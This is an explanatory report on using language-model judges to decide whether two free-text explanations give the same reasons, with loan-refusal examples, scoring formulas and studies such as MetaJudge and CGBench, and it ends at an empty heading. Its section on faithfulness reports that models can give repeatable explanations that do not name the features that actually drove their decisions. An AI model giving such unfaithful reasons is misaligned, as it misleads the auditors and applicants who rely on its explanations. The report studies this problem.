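# Language models as judges of whether two explanations give the same reasons

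## What does it mean for two explanations to give the same reasons?

A language model that makes or reports a decision can also write an explanation, a free-text statement of the reasons for the decision. Some studies call this a rationale. People outside the laboratory increasingly read these explanations. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes benefit agencies and computer access systems that decide requests by exact rules, while a language model writes the explanation that the applicant sees.

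*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that when a model is asked the same question twice, both its answer and its explanation can differ. Anyone who relies on the explanations, such as an auditor, then has to determine whether the reasons changed or only the words. A common way to do this for many pairs of explanations is to give both texts to another language model, the judge, with a prompt that asks whether they give the same reasons. The judge's output for each pair is the agreement rating, which is either a yes or no or a number on a scale.

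Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had models match clients with financial advisors and list the three client features that had most influenced the choice. When the models described features in their own words, the text in 92.9% of the list positions changed when they saw the same client again. When they had to pick from a fixed list of names, 23.5% changed. Most of the apparent change therefore disappeared when the models had to use fixed names. Some of the remaining change may be the same features in a different order, since the measure compares the lists position by position.

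### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose that a lender refuses a loan, and that four requests for the reasons bring back four texts:

- A: "The application was refused because the applicant's debts are too high for her income."
- B: "Her monthly repayments take up 55% of what she earns, so she could not carry another loan."
- C: "The application was refused because the applicant's savings are too low for her income."
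- D: "Her debts are too high for her income, and she has changed jobs three times this year."

A and B share almost no words but give the same reason, that she owes too much for what she earns. Changing "debts" to "savings" and "high" to "low" turns A into C, which gives a different reason. A score that counts shared words will therefore put A closer to C than to B. D gives A's reason and adds another.

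We can split each explanation into atomic reasons, which are single reasons that can be matched individually. Write R(X) for the set of atomic reasons in explanation X. Then R(A) = R(B) = {debts}, R(C) = {savings} and R(D) = {debts, job changes}. Two explanations give the same reasons if their sets are equal, and different reasons if their sets share no members. One contains the other if its set includes all of the other's reasons and at least one more. The remaining case is partial overlap, where the two share a reason and each also has one that the other lacks. An explanation that gave her debts and her savings as reasons would partially overlap with D.

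The scheme does not cover contradiction, which depends on what the reasons claim. "Her debts are modest for her income, but her savings are too low" contradicts A. C on its own does not, since a person can owe too much and save too little. In Arunkumar's example, which uses real public housing rules, a family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact bars it from admission. One explanation could name the assets and another the home, and both would be true. In Arunkumar's encoding of the rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 possible combinations of facts that lead to refusal involve two or more reasons, each sufficient on its own, though this is not a rate among actual applicants. A judge's rating that two explanations differ therefore does not show that either is mistaken.

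Real loan notices contain similar cases. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes sample refusal forms in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. On the first checklist, "Excessive obligations in relation to income" fits both A and B, and "Temporary or irregular employment" comes close to D's job changes. Nothing on the list fits C, so the lender would have to write in savings under "Other". The appendix also rules out ticking the nearest entry. A lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references", which differs by one word but names a different reason.

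### What the explanations have to agree about

All four loan texts agree on the verdict, which tells us almost nothing about whether they give the same reasons. There is evidence that people, as well as models, can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In natural language inference, a standard task in language research, an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found annotators with different reasons for the same label in 16 of 122 items (13%). *LiTEx* (2025), which sorts such explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, found more than one kind in 613 of 1,002 items (61%), although the explanations for each item all defended one label. The difference is probably due more to how finely each study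 divided up the reasons than to the annotators. Anyone who uses a judge to count "same reasons" will also have to choose how finely to divide them.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) looked at systems that grade other models' answers. These systems could reach the same verdict as humans for the wrong reasons, and even the strongest scored under 40% for consistency with the human reasons.

Two explanations can also give the same reason for different verdicts. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example from the sentence exercise in which two annotators both argue that the first sentence does not mention something, but one concludes "neutral" and the other "contradiction". In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé show GPT-4 defending both "genuine" and "fake" as verdicts on a hotel review by observing that it uses a lot of positive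 language.

An explanation's evidence, meaning the facts it cites, is a level below its verdict. B cites a figure, 55%, and A cites none. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) treats evidence as a separate component in its scheme for grading single explanations. An action and a reason make up a commentary, which becomes a justification only when evidence is added. A judge that compares evidence can therefore fairly label A and B as different.

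The same evidence can also support different inferences. In one LiTEx example, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One reasoned that people do not normally wear the two together, and the other that people do not wear tank tops in Alaska. In the loan example, a fifth text might say, "Her monthly repayments take up 55% of what she earns, which does not fit the income she declared." It uses the same figure as B, but as a reason to suspect her of misreporting. A judge that matched facts would pair it with B, though most readers would not.

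Explanations can also differ in how much weight they give each reason. D joins its two reasons with "and", which leaves open whether the debts alone would have been enough for rejection, whether it took both reasons, or whether the job changes were minor. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tests this in explanations of why a text is or is not toxic. If the verdict is "toxic", each reason should be sufficient by itself, since one breach is enough. If it is "not toxic", each reason is necessary, since dropping one leaves a possible breach unexamined. The same list of reasons could have either structure, so a judge that only checks whether the reasons match would miss the difference.

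"The main reason" can mean more than one thing. Pawar and colleagues changed a model's input to measure each feature's necessity and sufficiency. A feature scores high on necessity if changing it often changes the output, and high on sufficiency if keeping it while masking the rest often preserves the output. For the advisor task, rankings of the cited features by necessity and by sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. Two explanations could therefore name different main reasons and both be right, one about necessity and the other about sufficiency.

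So the judge's prompt has to state which level counts. For A and D, the answer is yes if D only has to cover A's reason, and no if every reason has to match. If only the main reason matters, the answer depends on how one reads D. A prompt that just says "do these agree?" leaves the choice of standard to the judge, which may apply a different one to each pair. *R-Align* (2026) gives its judge a more definite instruction. The judge compares a model's explanation of why one answer is better than another with a human expert's. It has to find the expert's "core decisive factors", ignore generic comments and check whether the model's explanation identifies those factors.

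CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets a different standard. It requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors it considered, but not to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A judge that followed this standard would accept A and B as the same. It would also accept two explanations that point in opposite directions, such as one that cites too short a stay and one that cites too long a stay, because both name the same factor. That may be tolerable in a notice to one applicant, but it makes the standard a poor way to detect that a model's reasons have changed.

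Arunkumar offers some evidence that the question put to a judge matters this much, from a task in which judges rated one explanation at a time. Three judges rated explanations of refused requests on whether the reasons were true, and separately on whether acting on them would get the request through. The right answer to the second question was computed exactly. Both sets of ratings were measured by the probability that an explanation that would work was rated higher than one that would not, where 0.5 is chance. On the same texts, GPT-6 Luna's ratings scored 0.62 when it was asked about truth and 0.97 when it was asked whether acting on the reasons would work. One of the other two judges scored only 0.67 on the second question, so a well-chosen question is not enough if the judge is weak.

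### Agreement, correctness and faithfulness

Agreement is a relation between two texts. An explanation is correct if it fits the facts of the case, so A is correct only if the debts are too high and that is a ground for refusal. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove the model's output. A high agreement rating establishes neither correctness nor faithfulness. Suppose that the applicant has small debts and that the model turned her down because of her postcode. The model may still give A, or a paraphrase of A, every time it is asked. A perfect judge would rate all of these explanations as giving the same reason, even though that reason is false.

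Pawar and colleagues come close to showing in practice that a model can give repeatable explanations without naming the right features. They ran their main tests with the fixed list of names, the format that had made the explanations most repeatable. In 57.6% of the advisor responses, at least one feature that the model had left out scored higher on necessity than the lowest-scoring of the three it had cited. The share was 25.8% when models rated the risk of prompts instead, but they had at most four features to choose from per prompt, compared with 18 in the advisor task. Each score rests on only three trials, so some of these cases may be noise.

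*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses a more direct test. If a model's stated reason is that the candidate lacked something, the test adds what was missing and checks whether the choice changes. The results were mixed, and one of the positive results depended on a single model.

Explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models' explanations to other models that had to predict how the first would behave, and for the best performers the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. That result depends on checking the predictions against actual behaviour, and a match between two explanations doesn't provide that check.

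The literature also uses "consistency" for several different things, which makes it easy to read too much into a result. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, mean consistency across related questions: a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can fly should not then deny that penguins can. Zhao and Daumé compare an explanation with its own verdict. Their starting point is the score

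C(e) = log [ M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, not a) ],

where M(e | q, a) is the probability that the model writes explanation e for question q given verdict a. The score is high if the explanation is much likelier under the verdict it defends than under the opposite one. In practice they compute the equivalent shift in the odds of the verdict once the model has read the explanation. On reviews of hotels and products, 62% to 86% of the explanations from three open models failed this test. Zhao and Daumé treat passing it as necessary for faithfulness, without claiming that it is sufficient. An explanation can fail it and still agree with every other explanation that the model gives.

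### Counting a judge's errors

Most published findings on the biases of judges come from preference judging, in which the judge reads two answers and chooses the better one. Bias in that task leads the judge to choose the wrong answer, whereas bias in judging whether two explanations give the same reasons would lead it to find too many or too few matches. The preference findings are a reason to test agreement ratings for bias, but they don't show that the ratings are biased.

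To measure it, one needs pairs that people have already labelled as same or different. Here is an invented set of 100 pairs:

| | People: same | People: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: same | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Judge: different | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of pairs people call the same that the judge also calls the same (76/80 = 0.95). The true negative rate is the share of pairs people call different that the judge also calls different (10/20 = 0.50). The ten pairs in the upper middle cell are false matches, which the judge calls the same but people call different. A and C would be a likely example. If the judge gives a number on a scale, both rates depend on the cut-off above which a pair counts as the same.

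The judge and people give the same label to 86 of the 100 pairs, but a judge that always answered "same" would agree with people on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and people each answer "same" and "different". In the table, c = 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.716, so kappa = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. A judge that always answered "same" would have a kappa of 0.

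Kappa also depends on the mix of pairs. If both error rates stay as they are but people call 95 of the 100 pairs the same, raw agreement rises to about 93% and kappa drops to about 0.37. Repeated explanations from one model may well have this few true differences, and in that case the true negative rate is the measure to check. Raw agreement and kappa are closer when the mix is even. In one of Arunkumar's checks, a human reader and an automatic one judged whether explanations would help the applicant. They gave the same answer for 95% of the items, and kappa was 0.91.

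The human labels need the same care as the prompt. Trained annotators can agree well when they know what to look for. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.86 with the LiTEx categories, and Hong and colleagues report 0.83 and 0.79 on two further sets. But they were sorting single explanations by kind of reasoning, and A and C could easily fall into the same category because both compare a sum of money with her income. Labeling pairs needs its own instruction, and the judge has to work from the same one. If people label A and D as the same because D covers A, but the prompt requires every reason to match, each such pair counts as an error by the judge, even though the people and the judge both followed their instructions.

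## How is a judge set up to compare two explanations?

There are two main designs. In the simpler one, the judge reads both explanations whole and returns a rating in a single call. In the other, a model first splits each explanation into atomic reasons, the judge scores how well reasons from the two explanations match, and ordinary code turns those scores into a rating for the pair. The second design takes more calls and has more steps that can go wrong, but it leaves a record of which reasons the judge matched.

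### One call on the two whole texts

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) uses a judge that makes a yes-or-no comparison. A first judge passes or fails short texts that explain recommendations to users, and gives its reason. A second judge compares that reason with a human rater's and returns either RATIONALE_AGREEMENT or RATIONALE_MISMATCH. The second judge runs only on texts that the first judge and the human both failed. This restriction is sensible because the verdicts already match, so the second judge only has to compare the reasons.

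Trained raters labelled 300 of these pairs, and the second judge's labels matched theirs 98.6% of the time, which leaves about four errors. If ten of the 300 pairs were real mismatches, and all four errors were mismatches that the judge labelled as matches, the true negative rate would be 0.6.

Other judges that compare whole texts return a grade. In *SurveyReview* (2026), GPT-5.2 compares a model's reasons for its assessment of a survey paper with a human reviewer's. It receives the survey's title, the quality being assessed and the two texts, and returns a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with several images each, uses GPT-4o to rate, on a five-point scale, how similar a model's reasoning is to a human's.

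On 50 pairs, the *SurveyReview* judge's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.80. Its scores therefore tend to be higher for pairs that people rate higher, but the correlation doesn't show whether they are too high or too low overall. A judge that scored every pair 0.2 too high would have the same correlation, but would count many more pairs as matches at any fixed cut-off.

A middling grade can also be hard to interpret. A 0.6 for the loan explanations A and D could mean that both cite the debts but differ on the job changes, or that they are loosely similar throughout. Describing each level in the prompt helps. *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time series, describes all five levels of its scale for grading reasons and ranks a contradiction below an omission. It then converts the grade s to a score between 0 and 1 with (s − 1)/4. On a scale like this, an explanation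 that calls the applicant's debts modest should score lower against A than C does, since C only leaves the debts out.

A yes-or-no judge can produce a number too, if the model's provider gives access to its word probabilities. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) has a model decide whether two answers to a question are the same, and computes

e = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)],

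where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the reply begins with "yes" or "no". If they are 0.60 and 0.20, e is 0.75. The task there was to compare short answers and not reasons, but the calculation is the same for both.

Whatever form the rating takes, a whole-text judge doesn't show how it reached that rating. If it answers "no" for A and B, which give the same reason, it may have treated the 55% as an extra reason, or it may have missed that repayments and debts are the same complaint. Researchers can ask the judge to write out its reasoning, but that is another explanation from a language model, and it may not be faithful either.

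### MetaJudge

The best-documented example of the second design is MetaJudge, which a team led by Alibaba's Qwen group introduced in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* in February 2026. The team wanted to know whether models doing preference judging, which means choosing the better of two answers, choose for the reasons that people give. The judge relevant to this report is the one that compared the models' reasons with the human ones.

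The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two answers and comment on them. The team took 250 examples each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, and had GPT-5 split the comments into atomic reasons. They instructed it to keep specific problems that the comments support, merge duplicates, and discard vague remarks and conflicting statements. They kept examples with three to seven reasons, and the average was 4.37.

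In one example, a user insists that a politician called Geoffrey Hurd admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Three experts commented on two replies, and GPT-5 reduced their comments to three reasons, all of them faults in the first reply:

- It claims without evidence that Geoffrey Howe, another politician, may have called himself "mesmerized".
- It doesn't refute the user's claim.
- It digresses into the difference between metaphorical and literal statements.

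GPT-5 discarded one expert's remark that the second reply was "less subjective". The team inspected 93 of these splits by hand and found them faithful to the original comments.

The resulting list is a cleaned-up merger of several people's views, which suits a benchmark but would suit an audit of loan explanations less well. If one explanation gives A's reason and the next only mentions "a weak overall profile", the auditor would want to see that the second is vaguer. A splitting prompt for an audit should keep vague reasons and never merge reasons from different explanations.

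Each tested model then chose between the two answers and listed its reasons in order of importance. The team fixed the length of this list, for instance at five, so that a model could not raise its score by listing as many reasons as possible. A limit of five also caps the score at 5/7, or 0.71, for the examples with seven human reasons.

Next, the judge compared the two lists and scored how far the model's list achieved each human reason. The prompt defines five levels:

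| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The reason is missing or contradicted, or appears only in vague terms |
| 0.25 | The model's reason mentions part of the point |
| 0.5 | It makes part of the point but has important gaps |
| 0.75 | It makes the main point but lacks a minor condition or detail |
| 1 | It makes the whole point, with its conditions and evidence |

Contradictions and omissions both score 0 here, so the distinction that *TS-Skill* draws is lost.

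Finally, the scores are combined under the rule that each reason may be used only once. Let s(i, j) be the score for human reason i and model reason j, and let π be a set of pairs in which no reason appears twice. Then

S_total = max over π of Σ s(i, j), summed over the pairs in π.

Rationale Consistency is S_total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all N examples:

RC = (1/N) Σ S_total / (number of human reasons).

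One published example has two sets of adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts gave four reasons: the first set omitted the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the second set, as the experts did. o3 scored 3 out of 4 because it identified the missing name, the broken limit and the missing idea. o3-mini scored 0 because it instead cited the words "Under 100 Characters" in the second set's heading, its use of emoji and its clearly labelled options.

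The judge can give partial credit. In a story comparison, the experts found one text confusing because it gave two characters the name Hinata. Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanation mentioned only that the text "has a Hinata dragon". The judge gave 0.25 for this partial match and 0 for the other two human reasons, so the example scored 0.25/3, or 8.3%.

Even the best of the 19 models the team tested reached a Rationale Consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini chose the better answer about as often as o3, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash trailed Gemini 3 Pro in a similar way. All of these models date from before February 2026, so the 0.4 doesn't show how current models would score.

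The team also used the matches to train models that choose between answers, with a reward that depends on the order of the reasons. The reward is the sum of the precision at each position where a reason matches, divided by the number of human reasons. For example, if there are three human reasons and two of a model's five reasons match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/2)/3 = 0.67 when the matches come first and second, and (1/4 + 2/5)/3 = 0.22 when they come fourth and fifth. If an explanation ranks its reasons, this is one way to account for the weight it gives each of them. Training on the final choice alone lowered Rationale Consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on both the choice and the reasons raised it to 0.37. A small Qwen model did the matching in training and DeepSeek-R1 did it in the final test, so the gain does not depend on using the same judge for both.

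### What it means when two judges agree

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tested whether the choice of judge matters by scoring the models' reasons with Qwen3 Plus and again with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The two sets of scores were almost identical, with an R² of 0.983 and a typical difference of 0.006. The paper's explanation is that matching reasons is easy enough for even a weaker model to do reliably.

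That may be right, but two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. If both accept "savings too low for her income" as a match for "debts too high for her income", their scores will agree and both will be wrong. The hand check of 93 examples doesn't settle this, because it covered the splitting and not the matching. The R² does show that swapping Qwen3 Plus for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't change the results much, which is useful if one is cheaper.

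A total can also be right when the pairs behind it are wrong. In the published scoring of GPT-5's reasons for the Thatcher example, the judge's output pairs the human reason about failing to refute the user with GPT-5's complaint about the digression, and the human reason about the digression with GPT-5's point about refuting the claim. The notes beside the output swap these pairs, which is clearly correct. All three human reasons score 1 either way. This could just be a slip in the table, but anyone who uses the pairs, for example to report which reason changed, has to check each one.

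The team also ranked the models on 207 creative-writing examples from a different group of annotators, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.85. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one group of annotators, but it doesn't measure how often the judge's matches are correct.

### Why each reason may be used only once

Suppose that the reference explanation of a loan refusal gives three reasons: the applicant's debts are too high for her income, her savings are too low, and she has changed jobs three times this year. A second explanation gives two reasons. The first is broad ("her finances are too weak and unstable") and the second is narrow ("she already makes large monthly payments"). A lenient judge might score them like this:

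| | Debts | Savings | Job changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and unstable finances | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Large monthly payments | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

If each reference reason is paired with its best match, even one that has already been used, the broad reason is paired with all three. The total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4, and the score is 2.4/3 = 0.80, which is very high for an explanation that never mentions savings or jobs.

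With one-to-one matching, the broad reason can count only once. If it is matched to the debts, the narrow reason has nothing left to match, and the total is 0.9. If it is matched to the savings, the narrow reason can match the debts, and the total is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Matching the broad reason to the job changes gives 1.3. The best total is 1.4, so the score is 1.4/3 = 0.47.

The result also depends on how the code searches for the best total. A greedy method takes the highest score in the table first, the 0.9, and ends up with 0.9/3 = 0.30. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, always finds the best total. *TS-Skill* used the greedy method to match events in time series and found that it gave the same result as the Hungarian algorithm on every row of a development sample, where lists rarely had more than ten events. This may not hold for reasons, since events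 probably have clearer matches. The greedy method also saves little computation on lists as short as those most explanations produce.

The judge also has to score every possible pair of reasons. MetaJudge's published prompt requests only the single best match for each human reason. In the example above, those matches would score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, all for the broad reason. The output would omit the 0.6, so applying a one-to-one rule to it would again give 0.30. *EnGRICH* (2026) adapts the MetaJudge approach, using GPT-5.5 for both splitting and matching. Its prompt requires a score for every pair and instructs the model not to choose the matching, which code then computes. The prompt also specifies that agreement on which answer is better doesn't count as a match between reasons.

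Studies of related tasks differ on how much the one-to-one rule changes the results. *NoRA* (2026) matched lists of actions that would be reasonable in a filmed situation. One-to-one matching lowered every system's score and reshuffled the middle of the ranking, with a correlation of 0.55 between the rankings with and without the rule. One model fell from fourth place to last. *CREDENCE* (2026) split sentences into claims and compared them with reference splits, and the rule had little effect. On one set of 100 examples, it lowered the score from 0.993 to 0.989. With scores that close to 1, nearly every claim must already have had a good match of its own. Explanations that partially overlap are probably more like the lists in *NoRA*.

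*CREDENCE* prefers free matching because two correct splits of the same text can differ in length, which is also true of explanations. One model might leave "her debts are too high for her income" as one reason, while another might split it into "she has large debts" and "her income is modest". One-to-one matching would leave half of the second version unmatched, although the two versions say the same thing. Free matching would not penalize this difference, but it would also not penalize the broad reason in the example above. Using the same model and instructions to split both explanations should reduce the problem. If it persists, the scores will be too low rather than too high, which is the better error for an auditor who worries mostly about false matches.

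### When neither explanation is the reference

Rationale Consistency is a recall score, the fraction of reasons in a reference list that also appear in the other list, so one text must serve as the reference. MetaJudge uses the human reasons, since they are the standard that the models should meet. But two explanations of the same decision by the same model have equal standing, and the score depends on which one is the reference. Explanation A gives one reason, and explanation D gives that reason and one more. Recall is therefore 1/1 = 1 with A as the reference and 1/2 = 0.5 with D.

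A symmetric alternative is

2S / (|A| + |B|),

where S is the best one-to-one total and |A| and |B| are the numbers of reasons in the two explanations. For A and D it gives 2 × 1/(1 + 2) = 0.67. This is the harmonic mean of the two recalls, better known as the F1 score. *EnGRICH* uses an F1 score to flag models that choose the better answer but give reasons that match the human ones poorly, with 0.5 as the cut-off.

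| Pair | Recall, A as reference | Recall, other text as reference | Symmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The formula is symmetric only if the individual scores are. MetaJudge's scale deducts points for missing detail, so B, which cites the 55%, might get full marks for covering A's reason, while A gets only 0.75 for covering B's. The simplest fix is to score each pair of reasons in both directions and average the two scores.

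Some purposes call for an asymmetric measure. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) wanted to find different ways of solving the same maths problem. They had a model summarise each solution as a short list of steps, then used embeddings (numerical representations of text) to measure the distance from each step in the shorter list to its nearest counterpart in the longer one. The score is the average of these distances. Several steps can match the same counterpart, and extra steps in the longer list don't add to the score, so a more detailed version of the same solution counts as the same. By this measure A and D would be as close as A and B, so it suits only the standard under which D just has to cover A.

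### Matching whole lists first

Before MetaJudge, D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024) matched reasons one by one in *MARG*. They built a system that used GPT-4 to write peer-review comments on scientific papers, and evaluated it by counting how many of the comments in real reviews it had also made. The judge had to decide whether two comments make the same request. The system wrote about 20 comments per paper and a human reviewer about five, so each review had roughly 100 possible pairs. Checking all of them individually would have been expensive.

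The researchers matched the comments in two stages. First, GPT-4 received the full lists of generated and human comments and named all the matching pairs. Its output varied between runs, so they ran it five times, shuffling the comments within each list and the order of the two lists, and kept every pair that came up at least twice. GPT-4 then rated each remaining pair separately on relatedness, from "none" to "high", and on whether the generated comment was less specific than the human one, equally specific or more specific. A pair counted as a match if its relatedness was at least "medium" and the generated comment was at least as specific as the human one.

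The first stage reduces the number of calls, but a true match that comes up only once in five passes never reaches the second stage. Under the specificity rule, the result also depends on which comment is the human one. If A were the human comment and B the generated one, they would match because B adds a figure, but they would not match if the roles were reversed.

D'Arcy and colleagues allowed a comment to match several others. They reported the share of human comments with a match (recall), the share of generated comments with a match (precision), and a version of the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap between two lists by their combined size. The number of matched comments can differ between the lists, so they used the average of the two numbers as the overlap. For A and D, the overlap is 1 and the index is 1/(1 + 2 − 1) = 0.5, against 0.67 for the symmetric score above. Two studies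 with identical matches can therefore report different levels of agreement.

The cut-offs made an even bigger difference. D'Arcy and colleagues compared their system with an earlier GPT-4 reviewer by Liang and colleagues. Under the most lenient rules, the earlier system had very high recall because its vague comments loosely matched many human ones. Its recall dropped sharply when they raised the required relatedness or specificity by one step. Their own system's recall fell little when they required more specific comments, but it did fall when they accepted only "high" relatedness. Some of the "medium" matches were doubtful. In one, a reviewer had objected that the datasets were unrepresentative, and the generated comment only requested more datasets.

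They also measured how well human reviewers of the same paper matched each other. Average recall was 9.4%, compared with 15.8% for their system, which had the advantage of writing about four times as many comments. Competent reviewers evidently raise quite different points about the same paper. These figures aren't comparable with MetaJudge's 0.4, which comes from a different task with different matching rules. But a similar human baseline for MetaJudge would make it much easier to tell whether 0.4 is low.

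### More than two explanations

An auditor who requests ten explanations of one decision can rate every pair and take the mean. With k explanations there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so

mean agreement = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ g(i, j), summed over all pairs with i < j,

where g(i, j) is the agreement rating for explanations i and j. Ten explanations make 45 pairs. If the judge reads each pair in both orders, to guard against position bias, that makes 90 calls. With atomic reasons there are ten more calls for the splitting. An audit of 1,000 decisions would then take 100,000 calls.

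The mean can hide the pattern the auditor is looking for. Suppose nine of the ten explanations cite the debts and one cites only the savings. The nine agree with each other in 36 of the 45 pairs, so the mean is 36/45 = 0.80. The mean would also be 0.80 if every pair agreed to that degree, with no outlier. Ju and colleagues met this difficulty with maths solutions, where a cluster of near-identical solutions can obscure a single different approach. They computed each solution's average distance from all the others and used the largest of these averages as the score for the maths problem. The equivalent for agreement is to look for the explanation with the lowest average. In the loan example, this is the one that cites the savings, with an average of 0.

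Each explanation appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A margin of error calculated as if they were will usually be too small.

A judge can sort all the explanations into groups in a single prompt, which takes fewer calls than comparing them in pairs. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does this with short answers to factual questions. The model returns a list of group numbers, such as 0 for two answers that name Paris and 1 for an answer that names Berlin. Ju and colleagues offer some evidence that grouping is harder than comparing pairs. On 100 maths problems, a model that read summaries of all the solutions at once picked two with different strategies 44% of the time, according to a separate judge. Their pairwise measure did so 53% of the time, and random choice 27%. However, the gap between 44% and 53% is small for 100 problems, and their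 measure also differed in using embeddings.

Another way is to compare each new explanation with one representative of each existing group. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* does this for short answers, starting with the most probable one. If ten explanations fall into two groups, this takes at most 17 comparisons instead of 45.

Both shortcuts assume that agreement is transitive, meaning that if one explanation matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which groups a model's answers by meaning, acknowledges that this can fail. Sameness of meaning is transitive in principle, but a classifier's judgments may not be, because it can make errors or accept pairs that are not quite equivalent. When that happens, the answers can be grouped in more than one way.

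With explanations, matching can fail to be transitive even if the judge makes no errors. Suppose explanation E cites only the three job changes. D cites both the debts and the job changes, so its symmetric score is 0.67 with both A and E. A and E share no reasons, so they score 0. If a score above 0.5 counts as a match, then A matches D and D matches E, but A doesn't match E.

The groups now depend on the order in which the explanations arrive. If D comes first, it becomes the representative, A and E both join it, and all three count as giving the same reasons. If A comes first, D joins A, and E starts its own group. If E comes first, D joins E, and A starts its own group. An auditor could therefore report one set of reasons or two for the same three texts.

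Requiring every reason to match avoids this, since equality between sets is transitive, although the judge's errors can still make its verdicts intransitive. Alternatively, one can group the atomic reasons instead of the explanations. The judge would sort all the reasons from all ten explanations into groups, such as debts, savings and job changes, and code would record which groups each explanation draws on. The auditor could then report that nine explanations cite the debts and one cites the savings. A mistake in the grouping would affect every explanation that gives the affected reason, so it would be worth having a person read the list of groups, which would not take long for ten short explanations.

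## How much does the wording of the judge's prompt matter?

A judge's prompt has to define a match, whether the judge compares whole texts or single reasons, and two researchers who mean the same thing may word the definition differently. Experiments on related tasks suggest that rewording the prompt changes a small share of a judge's verdicts when it asks a yes-or-no question and a much larger share when it asks for a grade. CGBench, a set of tasks in clinical genetics, provides the most direct test on pairs of explanations. It kept the definition of a match fixed and varied how much background the judge received.

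### Three prompts for the same comparison

ClinGen is a resource funded by the US National Institutes of Health in which expert curators record what scientific papers show about genetic variants. For each paper, they choose an evidence code and explain the choice. For example, the code BS3 means that well-established laboratory studies found no damaging effect on the protein.

In *CGBENCH*, Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) had language models choose codes for the same papers and explain their choices. When a model chose the right code, a judge compared its explanation with the curator's. The two explanations could still differ by relying on different experiments from the same paper.

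The judge's prompt defines a match as two explanations that refer to the same piece of evidence in the paper and draw similar conclusions from it. The judge should compare their content and ignore wording. Explanations can match even if one is much terser than the other or adds detail about the experiment. The judge should answer "no" if they contradict each other, cite different experiments, or draw different conclusions from the same experiment.

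Under these criteria, loan explanations A and B would match, because B's 55% only adds detail to the complaint about debts. The text that treats the same 55% as a sign that the applicant may have misreported her income would not match B, because it draws a different conclusion. The criteria don't settle whether A and D match, because D's job changes are a second reason rather than more detail about the first, and the prompt has no rule for extra reasons. An auditor who reused the prompt would need to add such a rule.

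The team wrote three versions of the judge's prompt. The task-agnostic prompt contains only the criteria and the two explanations. The task-aware prompt adds a description of the curators' task, the variant, the disease, its inheritance pattern, and the evidence code with its definition. The evidence-aware prompt adds the full paper to the task-aware prompt. For each pair, the team sampled 20 answers, swapped the order of the explanations to counter position bias, and took the majority answer.

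To choose between the prompts, they reviewed 40 explanations by GPT-4o and Llama 4 by hand, with the help of a medical trainee. They rated how well each one corresponded to the curator's on a five-point scale, counted 1 and 2 as different and 4 and 5 as the same, and left out the 3s. The judge did as follows against these labels:

| Prompt | True negative rate | True positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
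| Task-agnostic | 0.375 | 1.00 | 0.615 |
| Task-aware | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.744 |
| Evidence-aware | 0.375 | 0.85 | 0.723 |

The true negative rates matter most here. With every prompt, the judge accepted as matching more than half of the pairs that the reviewers called different (55% with the task-aware prompt and 62.5% with the other two). An auditor using a judge like this would miss most of the real changes in a model's reasons. The pairs were hard, since both explanations defended the same code with the same paper. The prompt's tolerance of extra detail may also have caused some of the false matches, if the reviewers were stricter about it.

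### Can the table rank the prompts?

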